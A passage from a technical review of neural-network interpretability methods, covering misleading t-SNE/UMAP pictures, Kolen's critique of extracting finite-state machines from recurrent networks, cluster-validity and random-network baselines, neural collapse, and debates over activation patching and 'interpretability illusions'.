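Bergam and colleagues demonstrate this on a well-known data set of 2,638 single cells, each described by 50 numbers. They built a second data set with much weaker clusters, and its t-SNE picture was practically indistinguishable from the original's. They also took 200 points that were all exactly the same distance apart and changed the distances by at most 1%. Different changes produced very different t-SNE pictures.

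The impostor keeps the order of every point's neighbours, from nearest to furthest, so it isn't pure noise. Someone who only wanted to know which cells resemble each other most could still learn that from the picture. But for functional codes the size of the gaps matters, because the later layers work with the original activation vectors. In those vectors, the groups may be 10.44 apart and the members of a single group 10.05 apart.

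The proof covers t-SNE and not UMAP, but adding a constant to every distance has no effect in UMAP either, because UMAP subtracts the distance to each point's nearest neighbour before it computes closeness. Bergam and colleagues also cite Chari and Pachter (2023), who found that both methods often misrepresent clusters and neighbourhoods in single-cell data. Gaps between clusters in UMAP's output are therefore no guide to gaps between the activation vectors, so the comparison has to use the vectors. This doesn't show that Lee and Vijayan's symbols are artefacts.

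### Kolen's fool's gold

Partitions can also mislead researchers about how a network computes. The dispute over this began with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and combine each symbol with the activation vector from the previous step. Around 1990, several groups trained such networks on formal languages, sets of strings that follow a rule such as "never three 0s in a row". They clustered the hidden vectors and drew an arrow from one cluster to another wherever a symbol moved the network between them. They treated the resulting diagram as a finite-state machine that the network had learned.

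Kolen argues in *Fool's Gold* that such a machine may be an illusion. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Two vectors in one cluster are only close together now, and in some systems small differences grow exponentially.

One of his examples takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it at each step and drops the whole-number part. An observer writes A when the number is below 1/3, C when it is above 2/3 and B in between. Starting from 0.2, the numbers are 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 again, so the record repeats A, B, C, B. Starting from 0.201 gives the same record for six steps. At the seventh step the numbers are 0.6 and 0.728, so the observer writes B for the first and C for the second. To the observer, whether A or C follows B also seems random, although the rule involves no chance.

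Smaller cells only delay the problem. Kolen simulated a recurrent network with three hidden units from a thousand starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The states all gave the same output at first, but by the seventh step they lay on both sides of the output boundary, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the network's whole range.

Kolen's other argument concerns the observer's choice of cells. In his example, an observer watches a white dot on a spinning wheel and notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. The record consists of runs of r and l whose lengths differ by at most one. Across wheels of different speeds, these records form a context-free language, which a finite-state machine cannot recognise because that requires counting. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the language becomes context-sensitive, a still more complex class.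 The wheel hasn't changed, so the apparent complexity must come from how the observer divided the circle.

Kolen is too generous in exempting feedforward networks on the grounds that each layer preserves neighbourhoods and clustering therefore works. Runaway divergence is less of a threat in these networks, because small differences have only a fixed number of layers in which to grow. But ReLU layers can merge distinct vectors, and a layer that does preserve neighbourhoods maps a continuum to another continuum, so the observer can still choose where to divide it.

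### Replies to Kolen

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, shows theoretically that a recurrent network that performs a finite-state computation must organise its activation space to mimic the states of the smallest machine that can perform it. The activations of such a network therefore have structure for a clustering method to find, but the result doesn't help a researcher decide whether a given network computes this way.

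Noise blurs the fine differences on which Kolen's examples depend, but it doesn't settle whether the clusters are in the activations or in the method. Casey inferred that noisy networks can perform only finite-state computations, but had to publish a *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* because the proof was technically incorrect. In *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, Maass and Orponen similarly conclude that arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce analogue computation to the power of finite automata. However, a finite number of states can still be extremely large, and these results don't show that k-means has found them.

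Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, offer an empirical test. They lay a grid over the activation space, build the machine that describes the network at that resolution, and merge the states that behave alike. Then they repeat this on a finer grid. If the network is a finite-state machine, the number of states should settle, and if it isn't, the number should keep growing. They trained networks with two hidden units on seven simple languages, and some of the results were:

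| Language and stage of training | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 |
| 6, once it had learned the training strings | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| 6, after further training | 3 | 3 |

The network for language 6 classified its training strings correctly at both stages, so its answers on those strings did not show which stage it was in. The change can also be sudden. For language 4, one more round of training changed the weights by only 0.004, and the machine shrank from over 2,500 states to four.

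The network for language 5 is a problem for the view that codes are clusters. Its machine has seven states, but Blair and Pollack describe its activation vectors as scattered points with no obvious clustering. Shea argued that clusters are the vehicles of content because the next layer treats nearby vectors alike. In this network, the relevant groups depend on what the vectors lead to and can't be identified from the distances between them.

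Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) answered Kolen with an experiment in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. For each of the same seven languages, they trained ten networks from random initial activations, clustered the hidden vectors with k-means for every K from 3 to 15, and merged the redundant states. On average, 75% of the 130 machines per language classified every test string correctly, ranging from 50% for the hardest language to 100% for the easiest. Many failures came from setting K below the number of states needed.

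This shows that the initial activations and the exact choice of K need not matter much when K is large enough. It is a weaker answer to Kolen. When a symbol took the vectors in one cluster to several different clusters, Wang and colleagues kept only the most frequent transition, and Kolen's splitting would appear in the transitions they discarded. They also judged each machine by whether it followed the language's rule, so a machine could score well while describing the network poorly. After ten rounds of training on one language, a network was right on only about 9% of strings of 200 symbols, while the machine extracted from it was right on all of them.

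Later methods build Kolen's definition of a state into the extraction. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, divide the activation space according to the network's functional behaviour. The method in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) starts with a coarse partition and splits a cell when the extracted machine and the network classify a string differently. The same approach could work for a layer of an image classifier. A researcher would merge the clusters that the later layers treat alike, increase K, and check whether the number of clusters left after merging levels off.

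### Checks for real groups

Several statistical checks compare a clustering with what one would expect from data without groups. The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie introduced in 2001, does this for the total squared distance W(K) that remains with K clusters:

Gap(K) = average log W(K) for reference data − log W(K) for the real data

The reference data are random points spread evenly over the same range. For the nine points, going from one cluster to two divides W by four. The drop is about the same for the reference data, so the gap doesn't grow and the statistic favours a single cluster. Two tight groups would have produced a much larger drop. The check can therefore find a single cluster, whereas k-means with K = 2 always returns two. However, evenly spread points are a poor reference for activation vectors, which hardly ever fill a box evenly even when they have no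 groups, because units correlate and ReLU produces many exact zeros.

A stricter comparison uses artificial vectors drawn from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. The researcher runs them through the whole procedure, including any UMAP step. If they give similar cluster counts and silhouette scores, the clusters in the real data are no evidence of groups. If they don't, the real activations are not Gaussian, but the difference could be a skew or a curve rather than separate groups. For a ReLU layer, it makes sense to match the mean and covariance of the values before the ReLU and then apply it, so that the artificial vectors have similar zeros. Lee and Vijayan do not report such a comparison in the symbol study, though it would take little compute.

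Another common check is to repeat the clustering with different random starts or different samples of images, and count how often two inputs that shared a cluster still do. If the partition changes a lot, its labels can't be codes that belong to the network. But a stable partition can still be arbitrary. Of the 36 pairs among the nine points, 28 are either together in both solutions or apart in both. With an elongated cloud of many points, k-means with K = 2 will cut across the long axis nearly every time because of the cloud's shape, not because of any gap.

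Assigning new inputs to existing clusters tests for recurrence. In the 2022 study, images that Lee and Vijayan had not used in training landed on much the same map units as training images of the same class. This rules out a map that had merely memorised its training set, but it is little evidence that the groups are discrete, because every new vector has a nearest prototype. In the nine-point example, an output of 2.6 would be assigned to the first cluster. Clustering two halves of the data separately and comparing the boundaries is a stricter test, though an elongated cloud can pass it too.

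Researchers may also want to test whether two clusters really differ. An ordinary t-test on the two clusters of evenly spaced points gives a p-value of about 0.003, which looks like strong evidence. But the t-test assumes that the groups were fixed in advance, and here k-means had put the low numbers in one and the high numbers in the other. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, confirm that classical tests produce too many false positives in this situation. Their remedy follows the approach that Gao, Bien and Witten developed for hierarchical clustering. It asks how often a difference this large would occur among only those data sets for which k-means would have returned the same clusters:

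p = P(difference at least as large as observed | k-means returns these clusters)

The probability is calculated as if the two clusters had the same true mean. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extends the approach to several clusters at once. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends it to single features, which in a hidden layer would be single units.

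A significant result from such a test doesn't establish that there are separate groups. The test assumes that every observation is its own true value plus bell-shaped noise, and it compares the average true values of the two clusters. If the nine numbers were accurate measurements, the true values behind 0 to 3 would be lower on average than those behind 4 to 8, so a significant result would be correct even though there is no gap between the clusters. The noise is also hard to interpret for a neural network, since most trained classifiers give exactly the same activations each time they process an image.

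### Neural collapse

The best case for real clusters comes from the layer just before the output. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied image classifiers that researchers kept training after they had stopped making errors on the training images. They found that the activation vectors in the last hidden layer approached a very simple arrangement, which they called neural collapse. It has four parts:

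1. The vectors of each class shrink towards their class mean, so that the spread within classes becomes negligible compared with the distances between them.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and point as far away from each other as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them is −1/(C − 1).
3. The output weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
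4. The network's prediction comes to match the class whose mean is nearest.

With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle and are 120 degrees apart when measured from its center. The angle is close to 90 degrees with 1,000 classes. Papyan and colleagues observed a tendency toward this arrangement in three families of networks on seven data sets, including ImageNet.

Fully collapsed activations would pass the checks above. Their natural number of clusters is the number of classes, and the gaps between clusters are large in the activation space itself. The scores hardly vary within a cluster and jump between clusters, as a discrete code requires. Because the output weights line up with the class means, there is also good reason to expect the output to respond to differences between those means.

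Collapse is a limit, however, and applies mostly to training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that it generally does not occur in the same way on test images. It also depends on how balanced the data are. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) studied recurrent networks that sort users' requests by purpose. The hidden states formed a distinct cluster for each purpose when the data set was balanced, but the clusters for rare purposes degraded when it was not. The paper also measures a cluster's separation from the others and its alignment with the output weights separately. It uses both to explain why a network does worse on some purposes than on others, so a clear cluster is not enough to ensure the right output.

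Even perfect collapse would produce only one pattern per class, a single linear step from the prediction, so the pattern would add little information beyond the prediction itself. Functional codes are supposed to show how the network arrives at its prediction, so we have to find them in earlier layers.

Lee and Vijayan observe that the outputs of the last hidden layer group by label, and they infer that earlier layers have clusters too. Since the same algorithm trains all the layers simultaneously, they find it natural to assume that all the layers work on the same principle. But training places very different demands on the last hidden layer and the earlier ones. The last hidden layer has only a linear step after it, and the easiest way to get large, correct scores from a linear step is to put all the vectors of a class in the same place. An earlier layer only needs to keep the classes distinguishable,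 because the nonlinear layers after it can bring the vectors of a class together.

The XOR network from the previous section shows this on a small scale. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) belong to the same class but lie at opposite corners of a square, so each is closer to both members of the other class than to its partner. Clustering the inputs by distance could not have found this class, but the hidden layer gives both inputs the pattern 10.

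In deep networks the grouping seems to tighten gradually. Hangfeng He and Weijie Su (2023) found that the spread within classes, relative to the spread between them, falls by roughly the same factor with each layer. If that factor were one half, a layer ten steps before the last would have about a thousand times the last layer's relative spread. Lee and Vijayan's results for ResNet18 with 1,000 symbols show a similar trend. The symbols gave the right label for 80.5% of the test regions in the fourth layer, 47.2% in the third, 27.0% in the second and 21.9% in the first. Earlier layers may have clusters that correspond to textures or shapes rather than classes, but neural collapse provides no evidence for them.

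Neural collapse may not even explain the symbols in the fourth layer. Papyan and colleagues used one vector for the whole image, which in ResNet18 is the average over all positions in the last block. Lee and Vijayan used nine separate vectors from one part of the image. Many different sets of local vectors have the same average, so the average can collapse to a single point per class while the local vectors remain spread out.

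## Would an untrained network show the same patterns?

Real clusters in a layer's activations may not come from training. Photographs of tigers already have similar pixel values, and a layer with random weights tends to give similar inputs similar activation vectors. A researcher therefore has to check whether an untrained network shows the same pattern before attributing it to learning.

### What random weights preserve

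Consider a wide ReLU layer whose weights are random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, with no added constants. Two inputs x and x′ pass through it as follows:

1. Each unit computes a weighted sum. The two sums differ by w · (x − x′), so inputs that lie close together produce similar sums in nearly every unit.
2. ReLU can't enlarge this difference. It keeps the difference if both sums are positive, shrinks it if only one is, and removes it if neither is.
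3. A single unit may respond to something irrelevant, but over many units the random weights average out. The angle between the two activation vectors then depends only on the angle θ between the inputs.

With angles in radians, the new angle θ′ is given by

cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

and the probability that a given unit is on for one input and off for the other is θ/π. Two inputs 10 degrees apart come out 9.8 degrees apart and differ, on average, in 10 of every 180 units. Two inputs 60 degrees apart come out 52.5 degrees apart and differ in 60 of 180. If the inputs form groups, the activation vectors form groups too, and both thresholding and k-means will find patterns that correlate with any class that has a distinctive appearance.

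Random weights can't do this for a class whose inputs aren't already close together, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the XOR task. These two inputs are 90 degrees apart, and a random layer keeps (1, 1), which belongs to the other class, between them. The pattern that (1, 0) and (0, 1) share in the XOR network's hidden layer therefore came from that network's particular weights.

After ten random layers, the 10-degree pair is about 8.4 degrees apart and the 60-degree pair about 26. The ratio between the two angles falls from six to about three, so the groups become less distinct. Images of the same class would therefore get closer with depth even in an untrained network of this kind, but not closer relative to other images. Lee and Vijayan measured distances on a map that adapts to each layer's overall spread, so random weights are a poor explanation for their finding that classes tighten with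 depth. Running their analysis on an untrained ResNet18 would be a better check, because the formula ignores convolutions and the shortcuts between ResNet's blocks.

He et al. tracked on/off patterns during training in 810 networks. On CIFAR-10, the redundancy ratio fell during training, which means that images shared patterns more often before training than after it, so shared patterns are not evidence that a network has learned.

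Their untrained MNIST networks grouped digits poorly, which seems to conflict with the averaging argument that similar images should get similar patterns. The likely reason is that these networks had only 40 to 60 hidden units. With 50 units, images 30 degrees apart differ in about 8 units on average and images 40 degrees apart in about 11, but each count varies by about 3 by chance, so the image with the nearest pattern is often not the most similar one. A wider random layer should group digits better.

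### Recurrent networks group recent inputs

Researchers noticed this problem in recurrent networks in the 1990s. *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* reports that randomly generated networks display a surprising amount of clustering, which Kolen used as a further argument against clustering hidden states. In *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance*, Christiansen and Chater trained recurrent networks on simple artificial languages and found that the hidden states had some useful organisation before training. They called this "architectural bias" and suggested comparing the states before and after training.

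Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain where these clusters come from. Write f_s(x) for the activation vector that follows x when the network reads the symbol s. Training usually starts from small random weights, and with small enough weights every such step is a contraction:

|f_s(x) − f_s(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|, with C below 1

Reading the same symbol therefore brings any two activation vectors closer together. In a network of N units with outputs between 0 and 1, two vectors can't be more than √N apart, so after r shared symbols they are at most C^r · √N apart. With 16 units and C = 0.5, two sequences that end in the same five symbols produce vectors at most 0.125 apart, whatever came before. After ten shared symbols, the limit is 0.004.

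K-means on these vectors groups sequences by their most recent symbols, much as a Markov model predicts the next symbol from the last few. The clusters are nested, because sequences that share their last two symbols lie inside the group that shares the last one. With four possible symbols, there could be 4, 16, 64 or 256 groups, depending on how many final symbols the sequences in each group share. A follow-up paper, *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyses the activations as fractals.

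To measure how informative these clusters are, Tiňo and colleagues ran k-means with up to 300 prototypes on the hidden activations of networks with 16 hidden units. For each cluster, they counted how often each symbol came next in a training sequence and used the counts to predict a test sequence. One data set recorded changes in the activity of a chaotic laser, sorted into four symbols. The other was a nested language in which the second half of each string mirrors the first, with 3 matching 1 and 4 matching 2, as in 1243. The scores below are the average surprise per symbol. Perfect prediction scores 0, and guessing evenly among the four symbols scores 1.

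| Predictor | Laser | Nested language |
|---|---|---|
| Best Markov model with variable memory | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters in the untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Clusters in the trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Trained network's own output | 0.14 | 0.52 |

On the laser data, the trained network's clusters predict as well as its own output, but the untrained network's clusters are nearly as good. They improve on uniform guessing by 0.83, compared with 0.86 for the trained network, so good prediction alone doesn't show that the clusters are states the network learned. On the nested language, the untrained network's clusters achieve only about two thirds of the trained network's improvement, because predicting the second half of a string requires remembering the whole first half.

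Architectural bias has a clear limit, since a network that loses information at this rate can't keep a permanent record. To apply the rule "never three 0s in a row" to a long string, a network has to retain a record of any violation, however long ago it occurred. Small random weights alone can't produce clusters that separate long strings by such a rule, and many of the machines that Wang and colleagues extracted are based on clusters like these.

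### Random transformers and random dictionaries

Recent work has found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a long list.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

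- the trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a version with every weight replaced by random noise, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights;
- a similar version that kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that stand for each word piece at the input;
- a control version of the trained model, which received a new random vector each time a word piece occurred.

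A language model described a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, using examples of text that activated each feature. It then used each description to judge which marked words had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores differed more in smaller models.

The control's failure suggests that the random versions had preserved information about which word was present. Even a random embedding gives the word "river" the same vector every time, and random layers carry much of that regularity forward. A feature that responds only to "river" is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different word pieces activated each feature, and found a difference that the description scores did not reflect. In the random versions, features tended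 to respond to one or a few word pieces at every depth, whereas in the trained model they responded to a wider range in later layers.

The overlap may also depend on the data. In a study of chess models by Karvonen and colleagues, sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues, who cite the study, suggest that concepts in language are often rare, such as a particular word, while useful concepts in chess need not be.

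These scores don't apply directly to clusters. Several features can be active for one input, whereas k-means assigns each input to exactly one cluster. The scores also measure how easy a feature is to describe, not whether it matches the network's predictions. But k-means depends on distances, and random layers tend to keep similar inputs close. In a random transformer, k-means would probably group many occurrences of the same word, such as "river", and those clusters would look meaningful. They would also help predict the next word in real text, because some words are more likely than others to follow "river".

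Another test is to randomise the method of analysis instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with trained language models by fixing parts of the autoencoder at random values. The restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single features match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers used the features to edit the model's output. Even successful edits therefore need to be compared with a random baseline.

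One type of restricted autoencoder let every direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves room for learning. The stronger evidence comes from artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three of four common autoencoder designs accounted for about two thirds of the variation but recovered almost none of the features. The fourth recovered 99.9% of them, though only 43% when some features were much rarer than others.

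The equivalent for k-means is to place the prototypes on randomly chosen activation vectors and never move them. If the patterns from these fixed prototypes predict the output as well as the original clusters do, the exact position of the clusters does not improve the prediction.

### How far above a random network?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels (small volumes of the scan) that seemed to respond to the photographs. With so many voxels, some will seem to respond by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

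For neural networks, the paper proposes a test against many random copies. The researcher computes a statistic T for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, then repeats the whole analysis on B networks with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get just below 0.05, and random networks need no training.

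The paper applies the test to probes in three experiments, each with 100 random networks. In the first, linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the layers of BERT, a language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results never differed significantly from those for the random networks, although the gap widened in later layers. In the second, probes identified parts of speech, and they did better on BERT than on the random networks only in the middle layers. A word alone reveals much about its part of speech, so a probe needs little additional information from BERT's layers.

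In the third, probes estimated the locations of places from their names in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. When the embeddings were passed through layers of random weights, the share fell to about 38%. The last trained layers explained significantly more of the variation than the random ones.

For a discrete code, T could be fidelity or mutual information. The researcher should rebuild the code map and choose K again for each random network. If the researcher tuned K only on the trained network, part of that network's advantage would come from the tuning.

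### Control tasks for codes

Hewitt and Liang proposed another kind of baseline for probes in 2019. In their control tasks, each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "river" might always be a 7. Because the labels are arbitrary, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. We learn little about how the network represents language from a probe that does well on both.

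**Random labels.** The simplest control for codes gives each input a random label and measures how well the patterns fit those labels on the same inputs. With two equally likely labels, patterns that each cover two inputs reach an average fidelity of 75%, because half the pairs share a label by chance. Patterns with four inputs each reach 69%. This control rules out the explanation that fidelity is high because there are many patterns with few inputs each.

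A version closer to Hewitt and Liang's would give random labels to whole classes. Lee and Vijayan's 78 classes come from 13 categories, such as dogs and trucks, with six classes in each. One could shuffle the classes into 13 invented categories and build a new look-up table from symbols to categories. If the symbols predicted the invented categories as well as the real ones, the table would only be recording which classes go together, and its success with "dogs" would not show that the layer has a code for dogs.

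A control network with random weights can rule out the explanation that the architecture and data alone produce the patterns. Matching the size of the random weights to the trained ones matters because Heap and colleagues found that their matched versions resembled the trained model more closely than the model at the start of training did. The control also needs a fixed target, because an untrained classifier may predict the same class for nearly every image, which would inflate fidelity but not mutual information.

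**Raw inputs.** Clustering the pixels or embeddings directly tests whether similarity between the inputs is enough to explain the result without any network. A comparison with random weights can't replace this test, as the experiment with place names shows. A layer that explained 42% of the variation there would beat the random layers' 38% but fall short of the embeddings' 45%. On MNIST, a nearest-neighbour rule classifies well over 90% of digits correctly from their pixels, so the 99.3% that He and colleagues achieved with VGG-18's patterns is a smaller gain than it looks.

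Training makes weights larger and pulls together inputs that have the same target, whatever the target is. To isolate this effect, researchers can train a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. If it shows similar patterns, they may come from optimisation in general, and we don't need to assume that the original network discovered something about the images to explain them. The second network has to memorise its labels, or its training isn't comparable.

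He and colleagues tried a milder version on MNIST, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels wrong. The patterns still grouped the digits, though less well. This doesn't show what full shuffling would do, because most labels were still right. They also tried to train networks on images of pure noise, but one network reached only 11.24% accuracy after 500 rounds, so it could not have served as a control.

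*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating the activation vectors at random. This control works only with some code maps. Rotation changes which units are positive, so it can test whether an on/off pattern depends on the particular units. But it leaves all distances the same, so k-means with the same starting vectors returns the same clusters.

### Old patterns in new use

Activation patterns can be a functional code without beating these baselines. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still performs a basic computation, such as preserving the structure of its inputs, and that a sparse autoencoder may describe that computation faithfully. Later layers can learn to use what random layers preserve. Heap and colleagues cite Zhong and Andreas (2024), who found that transformers could learn to carry out algorithms when only their embeddings were trained. Echo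 state networks have a trained output layer on top of a fixed, random recurrent layer, so every correct output depends on hidden patterns that are the same before and after training.

Suppose the original toy network starts with the random hidden units h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(2 − x), and its initial score is 0.3h1 + 0.2h2. That score is always positive, so the network predicts A for every input. Training then changes only the output weights, making the score h1 − h2. The hidden activations and their k-means clusters are the same before and after training. Moving an activation vector from one cluster to the other leaves the prediction at A before training but changes it afterwards.

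A baseline that measured how well the clusters match the true labels would show no difference between the two networks. If the labels are B, B, A and A, the better k-means grouping carries 1 bit of information about them in both networks. Measuring against each network's own predictions does show the change, from 0 bits to 1. But the idle third unit would show the same rise if it had been there from the start, so only an intervention could distinguish it from a unit that affects the predictions.

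## Does changing the pattern change the prediction?

If overwriting a hidden layer's activation vector changes the prediction, that shows only that the layer affects the output, which is expected because all later computation depends on it. For the layer's patterns to serve as a functional code, the prediction should change when the activation moves to a different pattern and stay the same when it varies within one pattern.

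### A paired test

When the patterns have prototypes, a researcher can check both halves of this condition, along with a control, by intervening on one layer:

1. Code swap: take an input with pattern c, choose another pattern c′, and add the difference between their prototypes, so that h becomes h + (p_c′ − p_c). The prediction should change to the usual one for c′.
2. Exchange within a code: replace h with the activation vector of another input that has the same pattern. The prediction should stay the same.
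3. Random displacement: move h as far as the code swap did, but in a random direction. The prediction should change much less often.

On/off patterns have no prototypes, but they can still be tested by exchanging activations that share a pattern. In the toy network, replacing (0.5, 1.5) with (1.5, 0.5) flips the prediction from B to A while the pattern stays 11, so the two-unit on/off pattern fails the test. Similarly, Lee and Vijayan's symbols stayed the same on attacked images whose predictions had changed.

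The two prototypes of the better k-means grouping differ by 2 in each unit, so a code swap adds 2 to one unit and subtracts 2 from the other:

| x | Vector | After the code swap | New score | Prediction | Random displacements that change the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, 3) | (2, 1) | +1 | B → A | 23% |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1.5) | (2.5, −0.5) | +3 | B → A | 42% |
| 1.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 2.5) | −3 | A → B | 42% |
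| 3 | (3, 0) | (1, 2) | −1 | A → B | 23% |

Every code swap changes the prediction, compared with about a third of random displacements. Exchanges within a cluster change none, so this grouping passes.

However, no input could produce any of the swapped vectors. Two of them contain negative numbers, which a ReLU unit never outputs. In the other two, both units are on and their outputs add up to 3, but any real input that turns both on makes them add up to 2. This is harmless here because only one linear step follows, but in a deep network, such a vector may cause later layers to behave in ways they never would with a real input.

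The random control also gets weaker in larger layers. In a layer of 512 units, a random displacement typically has only about 4% of its length along any given direction, so it hardly affects a score that depends mainly on one direction, and almost any deliberately chosen change would affect it more. A stronger control uses the difference between two real inputs with the same pattern, scaled to the length of the code swap.

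Swapping in the whole vector of an input from the other pattern avoids unnatural vectors, but the later layers of a feedforward network would then compute exactly what they compute for that other input. The swap would succeed at a rate equal to the pattern's fidelity, which the researcher already knows from recordings, and it would succeed every time for the patterns that rely on the idle third unit. Exchanges within a code test sufficiency and have the same limitation. They are more informative in a transformer if the researcher replaces the vector at only one word position, because later layers still combine it with the original context.

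Adding the difference between prototypes leaves the rest of h unchanged, but it changes every unit whose average differs between the two patterns, including units that don't affect the prediction. A successful code swap therefore shows that the difference between the prototypes affects the prediction, but not which units are responsible.

### Ablation and activation patching

To find the units responsible, researchers change some and leave the others alone. Ablation replaces a unit's output with a constant, usually zero or the unit's average over many inputs. In the toy network, h1 and h2 both average 1.25 over the four inputs. Ablation changes this many of the four predictions:

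| Units ablated | Set to zero | Set to their averages |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 0 |
| h2 | 1 | 0 |
| h1 and h2 | 2 | 2 |
| h3 (idle) | 0 | 0 |

Replacing only h1 or only h2 with its average makes that unit appear as unused as h3, because the other still varies enough to determine all four predictions. Replacing both has an effect, but it creates the vector (1.25, 1.25), which no input produces, so the network's response is a poor guide to how it normally works.

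Large networks can hide a unit's role in a similar way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that language models have backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when a researcher ablates another component. An ablation that doesn't change the prediction is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the ablated component.

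Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a real run. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation inserted. If the model now predicts "Paris", that component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

A patch can also replace only part of a component's activation. Many researchers expect a feature of the input to correspond to a direction in activation space, so they patch along a direction v of length 1:

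h_patched = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

Here h′ is the activation from the other run. The patched vector matches h′ along v and h in every other direction.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues show how such a patch can mislead. Their smallest example is a linear network that turns the input x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h2 + h3, which equals x. The output does not depend on h1. Changing h2 would change the output, but h2 is zero for every input, so h3 alone determines what the network normally outputs.

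The researcher now patches from x′ = 5 into x = 1 along the direction that mixes h1 and h2 equally. The two inputs differ by 4 in h1 and don't differ in h2, so the patch adds 2 to each unit and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched h3, but h3 hasn't changed. The patch has converted a difference in h1, which doesn't affect the output, into activity in h2, which is never active in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues call h2 a dormant pathway and call the result an interpretability illusion.

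They report the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model read sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, which it should complete with "Mary". They searched for a direction that carries the order of the names. One search covered the eighth MLP layer, a part of the transformer that processes each word position separately and that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. For each patch, they measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared, and how often the prediction switched to the other name:

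| What they patched in the MLP layer | Preference lost | Predictions switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction, minus the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The direction had a considerable effect, even though replacing the entire layer slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its result, the best direction removed 140.7% of the preference and switched 74.8% of the predictions. Makelov and colleagues accept that the model really uses that direction.

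Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that sound directions also fail the test for it. The test removes the part of a direction that the next weights map to zero, then checks whether the patch still works. In the three-unit network, h3 carries the signal, and patching its value from input 5 into the run on input 1 gives an output of 5. The test reduces this direction to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along what remains gives an output of only 1.8.

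That calculation leaves the direction with a length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. With a length of 1, the output is 5 again and h3 passes. But the mixture of h1 and h2 reduces to the same direction and also passes, so the test can't distinguish a sound direction from a dormant pathway in this small network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer outputs 768 numbers instead of one.

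Wu and colleagues also object to the measure. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the patch has removed about half of the model's preference for that name without changing its prediction. They regard a 4.2% success rate as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so three of them with this much influence could together change the answer. The two groups mostly agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found success rates of 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream.

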